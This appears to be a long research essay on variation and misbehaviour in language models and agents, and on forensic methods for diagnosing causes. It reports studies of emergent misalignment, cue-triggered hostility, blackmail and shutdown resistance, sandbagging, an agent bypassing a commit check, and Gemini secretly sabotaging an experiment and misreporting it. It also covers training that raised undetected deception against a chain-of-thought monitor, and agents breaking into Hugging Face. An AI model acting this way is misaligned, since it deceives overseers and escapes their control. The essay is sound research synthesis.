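The example also shows why outputs can vary even when a rule produces them. A language model's learned function gives probabilities. When the decoding rule samples from them faithfully, a model that answers A in 60% of runs and each of B, C and D in about 13% is doing what it learned to do in every run. Nobody can predict its next answer with certainty, but an engineer could estimate the proportions from one batch of runs and check them against a second. A decision rule would also have to predict how the proportions change when the question changes. Rounding differences on servers usually add only a little to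 this variation.

Answers can also vary because the question is unclear or the model has no preference. In one experiment that Graham and colleagues cite, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Forcing a choice may therefore have caused part of the earlier variation.

To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that were either high-stakes or had an obviously desirable answer. One asks whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They sampled each model 20 times per question and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in position $k$, the spread is

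$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic held about 1.06 positions per question on average.

Models trained further on narrow, deliberately bad data did much worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code had a spread of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time. Mixing harmless examples into politically slanted economics data restored the models' normal consistency, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials. Training can evidently make a model's answers vary more from one run to the next.

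The low figures for ordinary models don't prove that those models are coherent. Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions. They also turned reasoning off or set it low in the models that could reason before answering, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the most scatter in long reasoning.

A model can also be inconsistent in the same way on every run. Suppose it puts the chance of rain at 50%, and the chance of a delay at 80% if it rains and 40% if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, it should put the overall chance of a delay at 60%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) separates two ways of breaking this law by asking for the same probabilities in three wordings. If the answers scatter around 60%, the cause is sensitivity to wording. If the model gives 75% every time, its probabilities contradict one another in a stable way, which a test that measures only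 variation between runs would miss.

### Wrong answers and wrong aims

The sharpest criticism of the paper concerns its implications for misaligned AI. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM argues that bias due to a lack of ability differs from bias due to a wrong inclination. A small model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a physics question does not know the physics, and we cannot infer from its consistency what it would pursue if it were more capable. He also thinks the everyday meaning of "incoherent" misleads readers. By the paper's definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost entirely incoherent, although it hardly errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent.

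Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this criticism. They agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that parts of their paper overstated the implications for superintelligence. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", although its ICLR 2026 conference listing still has "incoherence". In their revised summary, they describe the relationship between model size and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the result for long tasks as their most robust.

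They kept their main argument but agreed that the broken model counts as coherent, since it fails in the same way every time. They would much prefer a powerful model with high variance and low bias, because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to stay the same from one run to the next. They expect measured trends in the two kinds of error to predict the behaviour of future systems better than thought experiments do.

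RobertM also suspects that a model that hides its aims could "look 'incoherent' but friendly" during testing. The authors replied that a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. That is true of the model's behaviour as a whole, but a test measures bias only on the questions it contains. If the model answers those questions in good faith, its bias on them can be close to zero whatever it would do elsewhere.

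Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a further limit. Bias can arise because a model misses its training objective or because the objective differs from what the developers wanted. The researchers think the second kind played no meaningful part in their tests, but they expect it to dominate in systems with poorly chosen objectives as the other errors shrink. They therefore advise worrying relatively more about faulty rewards. OpenAI's goblins were an error of the second kind. The rewards favoured them, so a better learner would have picked up the habit faster.

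The experiments give decent evidence about how the tested models' answers vary on tasks with known answers, but very little about whether a model has a stable aim, because hardly any of the tasks would reveal one. Even the questions about being disconnected measure only a model's self-reports. On one of these questions, Sonnet 4 switched between the two offered answers almost from sample to sample, but Hägele and colleagues picked that question because its variance was among the highest.

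### Agents on repeated runs

Runs of an agent can differ in more ways than single answers can. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates consistency of outcome (whether the agent succeeds each time), of trajectory (whether it takes similar actions in a similar order) and of resources (whether it uses similar amounts of computing and money). The actions can vary while the outcome stays the same, as when an agent fails every time but in a different way.

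The environment can also cause differences, for example when a website changes between two runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) removes that cause by giving agents simulated tools that always return the same result for the same request, so any remaining variation comes from the model.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs of agents answering questions, ten for each combination of question and model. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 2.3 different sequences of actions per question, Gemini 3 Pro used 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B used 4.2. Consistent behaviour generally went with correct answers, but the pattern reversed on hard questions. Agents behaved consistently in 61 combinations of hard question and model, and were wrong in 52 of them.

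Long tasks make the differences between runs much larger. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), language-model agents managed a simulated vending machine over a very long period, repeating simple jobs such as ordering stock and setting prices. The same model could make a profit in one run and fail in another. In the failed runs, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot their orders or went off on tangents, and they rarely recovered. Even the models that did best overall had runs like this.

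Memory limits are an unlikely explanation for the breakdowns. A long run fills the context window, so the agent can no longer see earlier events, but the breakdowns showed no clear connection with the moment when the window became full. Difficulty is not a good explanation either, because each job was easy and the same agent often did it properly.

More plausibly, small differences accumulate. If an unlucky draw leads an agent to conclude wrongly that a delivery has arrived, its later decisions build on that mistake, just as a model's text continues from a corrupted token. One could test this by saving a run just after the mistake and restarting it many times from that point. If nearly all the restarts break down, the text so far is enough to cause the breakdown. If few do, the agent usually recovers from the mistake, and later bad luck also contributed to the original breakdown.

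*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests similar tests for agents that take harmful actions. The agent may have lost track of an important fact from early in the context, never looked for it, or considered it and acted badly anyway. Repeating the fact just before the decision should correct only the first kind of failure. The post predicts that this kind dominates in long runs. That is plausible, but its author has not run the tests.

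Newer models do much better, at least on average. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder successor, with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. In early 2026, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

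Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a competitive version where several models ran rival machines and could email one another. That figure is not comparable with the single-agent scores, because prices depended on what the rivals did.

Averages also hide the variation between runs that made the original test interesting. Five runs that each end with $8,000 have the same average as four that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing. Higher averages show that agents manage the business better, but only the separate results would show how often one still goes badly wrong.

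### One model run many times, or many models trained

In statistics, the variance of a learning method usually means how much the resulting models differ when researchers retrain a model with different seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training data. Hägele and colleagues note that they use the term differently, keeping one trained model and varying only its input examples and its sampling.

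The two kinds of variation can be entirely separate. Suppose the right answer is A, and two models trained with different seeds always answer B and always answer C. Each has an error-incoherence of 0, because neither ever changes its answer. Across the pair, however, the average answer is half B and half C, so bias² is 1.5 and variance is 0.5. The same errors now have an error-incoherence of 0.25. In general, if $f_{s,r}$ is the answer of the model with seed $s$ in run $r$, the total variance splits into two parts:

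$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f_{s,r}-\bar f\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|f_{s,r}-\bar f_s\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f_s-\bar f\|^2$$

Here $\bar f_s$ is one model's average over its runs and $\bar f$ is the average over all models. The first part is variation between runs and the second is variation between seeds.

A 2025 study by Bui, Savova and Wang, cited by Hägele and colleagues, found that language models fine-tuned with different seeds can have identical accuracy but disagree on 70% of individual predictions. Hägele and colleagues also cite evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models grow. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns repeated fine-tuning and the second concerns models in general.

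Nakkiran's adversarial examples exploited errors that one network makes in every run but other networks trained the same way don't make. Averaging more runs of the same model wouldn't remove such an error, but averaging the answers of several separately trained models could reduce it. If all the models make the same error, neither kind of averaging will help, and developers have to look for the cause in something the models share, such as their training data.

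## Chatbots and agents that appear to turn hostile or go out of control

A chatbot that recommends robbing a bank, or an agent that disables its shutdown mechanism, seems to have turned against its users. Sometimes training has given the model a broad tendency to produce harmful output. In other cases, the model has misread its situation, or a line in the prompt has made drastic action more likely. These causes can produce similar output, so researchers have to vary the training or the situation to find out which tendency, if any, the output reflects.

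### From insecure code to hostile answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it hostile on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers included no warning about the flaws.

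The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. In a follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

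*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises two control conditions that narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become hostile, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause hostility. Models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching did not become hostile either. Both the original data and the teaching data contain insecure code, but the assistant harms the user only in the original data. The model trained on that data seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would write answers that quietly harm the user.

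Fine-tuning raised the rate of hostile answers from zero to one in five, so the hostility reflects something the model learned, even if sampling determines when it appears. A user who saw one hostile answer and four normal ones might still call the model erratic, and its error-incoherence on such a question would be high (0.8 on the Brier version).

### Persona features

OpenAI researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first showed that the misalignment can arise without training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers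 in the same fields had no such effect.

A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the loss of safety training does not fully explain the effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

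To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j$$

As in image classifiers, a feature is a direction, here $d_j$, and $a_j$ is its strength. Most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given piece of text. Wang and colleagues compared the average strength of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 candidates whose strength had risen. They tested these by steering, which adds a multiple of one feature to the vector while the model writes:

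$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_j$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly, and the researchers named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, since strong enough steering could break the model.

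This is better evidence than a logit lens reading, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it. The chains of thought support the same conclusion. After training that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini sometimes described itself there as something other than ChatGPT, for example by saying it had a "bad boy" persona.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reported similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of misalignment.

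They also searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for text that matched the features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Plausibly, pre-training teaches a model how villains talk, and narrow fine-tuning then makes the assistant more likely to talk that way in its own answers. The search shows what the features respond to, but not whether these documents created them. Testing that would require training a model without such documents and repeating the fine-tuning.

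### Hostility behind a cue

Wang and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code returned to normal after further training on about 200 harmless examples. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that such a repair can look more complete than it is. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the original training, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

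Mixing the two kinds of data had a similar result. In mixtures with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With the Python instruction, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%. With the same instruction and mixtures, GPT-4.1's rates were 31.2% and 43.3%.

In a smaller experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish also contained a poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

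The training loss gives a reason to expect this. Consider only the choice between a poisoned recipe and a safe one. A model that took no notice of fish would do best by poisoning one recipe in five, and its average loss would be

$$-0.2\ln 0.2 - 0.8\ln 0.8 \approx 0.50.$$

A model that poisons every fish recipe and no others can bring this loss close to zero. Training on the safe recipes therefore pushes the model strongly to limit the poison to fish, and much more weakly to stop poisoning altogether. When every example is insecure code, no contrasting examples confine the behaviour, which may be why the original models were hostile on so many subjects.

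In the follow-up, GPT-4.1 models in the teaching control, trained on insecure code with a stated educational purpose, do become misaligned if the test question says that the task is for educational purposes. They behave well otherwise, so the stated purpose in training evidently matters, but it confines the hostility to such questions instead of preventing it.

### How general the effect is

Replications of the insecure-code experiment have found different numbers of affected models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned consistently. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in four model families and found lower alignment after insecure code in all of them. The two results are compatible because the second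 paper's models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and a still larger Qwen model.

Small models can show the effect if they are trained on different data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used three new datasets to create small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier ones. It reports the effect even in a model with half a billion weights. Wang and colleagues also found that bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code. Insecure code therefore seems to be a rather weak trigger that only some models generalise from.

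The hostility also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to each question would be from its internal numbers before fine-tuning. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment, but found no convincing one. This agrees with a result by Soligo and colleagues, summarised in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), that becoming a generally bad character is an easier solution for the model than learning the narrow behaviour alone.

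These findings may not fully apply to ordinary chatbots. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's internal numbers, even when the model processes random text. Such models may be poor stand-ins for those with ordinary, varied training. Wang and colleagues found milder effects with more natural data. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

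In the fine-tuned models, though, the decision rule "answer as a villain would" predicts replies on subjects the training did not cover. The recipe and Python experiments show that the rule sometimes applies only under a certain condition. These outputs fit a rule better than most strange outputs do, partly because the researchers who studied them had also caused them.

### Mistake or misalignment

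When an AI company catches an agent deleting the code that monitors it, the company does not know what caused the deletion. The agent might have been trying to make a program run faster, in which case a filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them could be enough. If the agent was trying to escape monitoring, it would probably find a way around the filter.

This example comes from *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post that calls the investigation of such cases model forensics. Following earlier work by Rohin Shah and colleagues, the post classes a harmful action as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead anyway.

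The definitions depend on what a model "knows", which is hard to establish even for models that researchers have made hostile. In *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026), GPT-4.1 models rated themselves as more harmful after emergent misalignment and less harmful after retraining. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a post on the same study, reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between the models' self-ratings, their stated intentions and the harmfulness of their output. But the post leaves open whether the models were reporting on themselves. Villains in stories usually admit to villainy in some way, so a model that had adopted a villain's persona might call itself harmful without any self-knowledge.

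Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Model Incrimination*, propose a method in two steps for actions whose cause is unknown:

1. Read the chain of thought in many runs to form hypotheses about why the model acted.
2. Work out what each hypothesis predicts, then change the prompt or the environment and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

Singh and colleagues practised on six simulated environments in which agents do something that looks bad. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes a shortcut past a software check. In another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately underperforms on a mathematics test after being given documents about what will happen if it scores too well. Several frontier models also exploit the way a task is scored, and the researchers conclude that only the stronger ones do so strategically.

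Nobody can look up the true cause in these cases, because the researchers did not train the behaviour into the models. They rely instead on agreement between independent experiments. *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, an earlier post by the same group, warns that such tests can easily mislead if the environment is contrived. The group therefore prefers environments where the user's wishes are clear, the task can be done honestly, and no line in the prompt nudges the model towards the bad action. The task must be possible to do honestly because an agent that cheats on an impossible one may have had no other option.

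### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

In the Kimi environment, a user gives the agent a small job on a software library. The agent must add an automatic check for type errors (places where the code handles one kind of data as if it were another), add a marker file, and commit the file (record it in the project's official history). But the library already contains many type errors, so the new check blocks the commit. The agent can either fix them all or violate its instructions by working around the check. Kimi worked around the check in 13% of runs.

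Its chains of thought suggested a motive. They often remarked that "fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and sometimes argued that Kimi's approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers tested three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi avoids effort | With fewer errors to fix, it should use the workaround less often | The rate fell smoothly |
| Kimi mistakenly believes that it should leave the errors alone | When asked about the situation in the third person, it should sometimes advise leaving them | It never did |
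| Kimi knows that the user would object | After cheating, it should more often choose a narrow review that would miss the workaround | Its choices showed no such pattern |

The conclusion was that Kimi has a real disposition to avoid effort, with no substantial evidence of misalignment.

The first result is good evidence that the number of errors matters, but it does not fully separate effort from other causes. The model might also worry about overstepping, as an engineer might when changing hundreds of lines in a library after the user asked for one new check. That worry would also fade as the number of errors fell, though the third-person answers count against this explanation. A further test could keep the number of errors the same but supply a command that fixes them automatically. The model should then stop cheating if it was avoiding effort, but not if it was worried about the size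 of the change.

The second result moves the case closer to misalignment under the definitions. If Kimi always advises fixing the errors when asked about them, it has the information needed to see that its workaround is wrong, which rules out an innocent mistake made from ignorance.

Much therefore depends on the third result, which is an absence of evidence. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and list several ways it could mislead. Kimi may have recognised the review as a test, or found the choice confusing. It may also have known that the user would object and still been unwilling to hide what it had done. And because Kimi cheated in only 13% of runs, a hundred runs would contain about 13 relevant cases, so a small difference could go unnoticed.

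### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

In 2025 Anthropic and its collaborators reported that models from across the industry would blackmail a user in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. The prompt told the model to analyse its situation and what that implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%, according to the warning-shot post. The drop casts doubt on the obvious interpretation that the models had learned to protect themselves.

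The instruction does not mention blackmail, so its effect resembles that of the three mild lines that preceded Grok's antisemitic posts. It accounts for most of the original rate in this scenario, but not for the remaining 18%. That rate would be alarming in an office assistant, although a scenario built to provoke blackmail is a poor guide to how assistants behave in offices. Macar and colleagues also found that sentences about self-preservation in the chain of thought, the motive a reader would notice first, had a negligible effect on how often models resorted to blackmail.

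Training seems to be part of the explanation. The 2026 research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises Anthropic's account in *Teaching Claude Why*. The company's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so in agent settings its models fell back on pre-training patterns influenced by science fiction. One piece of evidence is that misbehaviour rose sharply when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

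Retraining experiments support this account. When Anthropic trained a model on 10,000 examples of refusing in nearly identical dilemmas, its rate of misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Adding explicit ethical reasoning to the same answers reduced it to 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a dilemma reduced it to about 1%, even though the model in those examples is not an agent and nobody threatens it. Both the prompt and the training therefore affect how often the behaviour occurs.

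The second reanalysis concerns apparent resistance to shutdown. In the original experiment, models working through a list of mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, even when they were told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models could not tell whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. They added a sentence giving the shutdown instruction priority, and the resistance disappeared.

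A strong tendency towards self-preservation should have persisted despite that sentence, so the result counts heavily against one, but a clear order could have outweighed a weak tendency. One could test for a weak tendency by announcing a shutdown after the last problem is finished. The model would then have no task left to protect, so any resistance would need another explanation.

### When the model recognises the harm

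Confusion is a poor explanation for some cases. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behaviour by newer models in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent, objected to an experiment, but the project lead overruled the objection. The agent then secretly altered the experiment so that it would have no effect and reported that the run had gone normally. It had reasoned that open resistance would fail and that it should therefore act subtly. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly.

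Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly. The secret cases look like misalignment by the definitions above, since the agent's reasoning refers to the conflict and the need to hide.

Two facts weaken the conclusion. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that provoke such behaviour, partly by adjusting them against this model, so the rates don't allow a fair comparison between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, and a model that takes the situation for fiction may act out a rebellion because that seems to fit the story. Gemini interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, too small a difference to show whether the suspicion mattered.

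An agent that isn't scheming can also recognise that an action is harmful and still take it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using harmful tasks and nearly identical harmless ones. When the agents could reason first, they judged that they should stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and only 9% to 15% of the harmless ones, but they often still confirmed the harmful action. Asking them for the judgement lowered the rate of harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points with reasoning and 5.3 without.

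These agents meet the definition of misalignment, since they registered the harm and proceeded, but nothing in the result suggests that they were pursuing a goal of their own. It looks more like their judgement failed to influence their actions, and neither "mistake" nor "misalignment" describes that well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) offers a third category. A model can act badly because it misunderstands the situation or prefers a bad outcome, but also because it has the right information and does not act on it. The study found cases where a model behaved poorly while the relevant information remained available inside it. Kimi's third-person answers would fit this description rather well.

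### What behaviour can show about motive

Forensic investigators have to infer one cause from behaviour that several causes could produce. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a prompt gives a model the aim of deceiving someone, the prompt and the training fully explain the deception, so there is no need to assume that the model has an aim of its own. According to the paper, no known experiment establishes such an aim from deceptive behaviour.

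This is a serious objection to calling a model a schemer. It matters less to what the model learned, because training also produces a readiness to adopt whatever aim the prompt suggests. Developers would want to know about that readiness even if the model had no aims.

A model may also lack a single motive to discover, a point the warning-shot post credits to Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic. One part of a network may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it, or the network may encode different beliefs at different positions in the text. The post therefore defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behaviour across many contexts. On that definition, "Kimi avoids effort" is a decision rule, judged by how well it predicts behaviour. This seems right to me for predicting behaviour, but it makes the word "knew" in the definition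 of misalignment harder to apply, because a network divided in this way could both know and not know.

Critics can also object to the evidence for innocent explanations. The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have benign causes, and says they were chosen to emphasise the point. A list compiled this way shows that such explanations are possible, but not how common they are. Reports of alarming behaviour have the opposite bias because researchers find these behaviours by searching for them, as the UK's AI Security Institute notes in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* likewise warns that many of the best-known cases come from staged stress tests.

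Gram, a Google DeepMind study summarised in the May and June digest, provides a less selective sample. Its automated tester had instructions not to nudge the models. Gemini models committed sabotage in 2% to 3% of runs across 17 scenarios. Most of the misbehaviour came from overeagerness, such as playing along with the scenario as fiction or pursuing a stated target past limits that the user had only implied. Removing threats or spelling out the limits brought sabotage close to zero. But reasoning that resembled scheming rose from 0% in Gemini 2.5 Pro to 10.6% in a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the misbehaviour may not stay mostly benign.

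A chain of thought may not reflect the computation that produced the action. Singh and colleagues use it only as a source of hypotheses, which protects them from believing a false explanation, but they may not think to test the real reason if it never appears in the text. The digest describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about a monitor that reads chains of thought. For one model, the rate of undetected deception on a task rose from 1.7% to 25.7%, although the effect collapsed when other text made up most of the training data.

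Counterfactual tests can also mislead. In another of the ten cases, Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt for solving mathematics problems, and it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post concludes that the cause was poor judgement, but a model that cheated knowingly might also stop if it had to report on itself. Making the model write an equally long note about something else, and separately reminding it of the rule without requiring a report, would help distinguish the two explanations.

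Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that many studies of human-like misalignment need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them. Studies that find no such misalignment in a model should meet the same standard.

### Confusion that comes from training

Behaviour that has an innocent explanation can still reflect what a model learned. When DeepSeek R1 underperformed on the mathematics test, it had often taken the documents about high scores as an instruction to do badly. The warning-shot post suggests that because the material in a reinforcement learning task is usually there because the model needs it, a model may learn to treat any surprising document as a hint about what to do. If so, R1 misunderstood the user by applying a habit that had probably helped it in training.

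When testers gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake search results that defamed Anthropic, it made up other results instead of reporting them, which looked like deception to protect the company. Anthropic investigated and found that the model had taken the fake results for a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack a model, and that training had taught it to ignore such text. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treats test environments as puzzles that need an unconventional solution, or as simulations in which actions have no consequences.

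All three explanations use "confused" or something similar, and all three describe a learned tendency. They also predict behavior in harmless situations. If R1 reads surprising documents as instructions, an irrelevant note praising short answers should make its answers shorter. If Gemini models cheat because they take a puzzle to be a game without victims, they should cheat less against a human opponent. In a similar test reported in the post, Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated blatantly on puzzles, and prompts did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a person.

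The same reasoning may apply to the most serious incident so far, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. If that is right, the agents were not rebelling, and training that rewards high scores would be expected to produce a strong tendency to work out how a task is scored. After incidents involving its own models, Anthropic said in September that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour.

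Clarifying a prompt removes the confusion in one situation but doesn't change the model's habit of treating every odd document as an instruction. To test whether training caused the habit, developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, adding irrelevant documents to one copy's environments. If only that copy loses the habit, the habit was learned.

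## Finding and explaining the cause of a strange output

Training two copies of a model to trace a behavior to its source is expensive, and the work is wasted if a faulty chip caused the strange output. Engineers can rule out many causes with cheaper tests first. The sequence below combines tests that researchers used separately in the cases described above. It starts with causes outside the weights and ends with the training history.

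### From the saved request to the training history

The engineer first needs a record of the model's exact input, including the system message, tool results and any summary of earlier text, along with the version of the weights, the decoding settings and the type of chip. The user's message alone is not enough, because the surrounding software adds text to it and sometimes loses text, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. If the record contains a stray instruction or lacks part of the history, the engineer can restore the intended input and run the model again. A normal answer then shows that the input made a difference, but the weights may still be part of the cause, since another model might have handled the same bad input well.

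The next step is to run the same weights on the saved input with software that the engineer trusts, preferably a slow and simple version on different hardware. The engineer can feed the original answer back in token by token, which is more useful than generating a new one, and read the probability that a correct run would have given each token. If the service used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.99, for example, a token far below the cut-off proves there was a fault, though a token near it may only reflect rounding. This check also works for faults that appear only on busy servers, because it examines the text that the busy server produced.

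*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026), which is about causal networks in general, not language models, suggests a way to locate a fault more precisely. It separates errors in recording a value from errors in producing it, and only the second kind affects what comes later. Suppose a saved English answer has a Thai greeting in the middle. If the display software inserted the greeting, the model never received it, so the trusted software should usually assign the words after it a higher probability when the greeting is deleted. If the sampler chose the greeting, the model continued from it, so those words should usually be more probable with the greeting left in.

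If the probabilities match those of a correct run, they also show how much the random draw contributed to the strange output. A strange word with a probability of 0.0005 was an unlucky draw, but if its probability was 0.4, the engineer has to explain why the learned function favoured it. If the output is stuck in a loop, the engineer should also check the total probability of all the words that would end it.

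Repeated runs then measure how often the failure occurs, but rare failures need a lot of them. If a failure has probability $r$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-r)^n .$$

Zhipu AI's garbled text appeared about four times in 10,000. At that rate, 100 runs have a 4% chance of showing the problem, and a 95% chance takes about 7,500. A hundred clean runs only make it unlikely that the failure rate is above 3%.

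Once the failure recurs, the engineer can write down what each suspected cause predicts, then change one feature of the input at a time. If the failure persists without the suspected feature, that feature was not necessary. If the failure disappears, the conclusion is less certain, because one edit often changes several things. For example, deleting a line from a prompt also shortens the prompt, so it helps to replace the line with a neutral one of the same length.

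Looking inside the network takes more work. Steering a feature or switching it off can show that the feature contributes to the failure, which a logit lens reading cannot do, but it does not show why the network has the feature. To find out why, the engineer needs checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the data and rewards used between them. A failure that is already present in the base model did not originate in reinforcement learning. If the failure appears between two checkpoints, something in that interval probably caused it, but thousands of things may have happened in that time. The engineer can isolate the cause only by retraining with one of them changed.

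| Cause | Telltale result | Fitting repair |
|---|---|---|
| Execution fault | Trusted software gives clearly different probabilities for the same input | Repair the software or replace the hardware |
| Wrong or missing input | The failure stops when the engineer restores the intended input | Correct the prompt or the program that assembles it |
| Decoding rule | The probabilities are reasonable, and another rule produces normal text from them | Change the rule or its settings |
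| Undertrained token | The failure follows one vocabulary entry and stops when the same word is split differently | Delete the entry |
| Misleading cue in the data | The failure follows the cue from one input to another | Change the data and retrain |
| Faulty reward | The habit grows during reinforcement learning, and outputs that contain it score higher | Correct the reward and retrain |

Several rows can apply at once, as they probably did to Grok's antisemitic posts.

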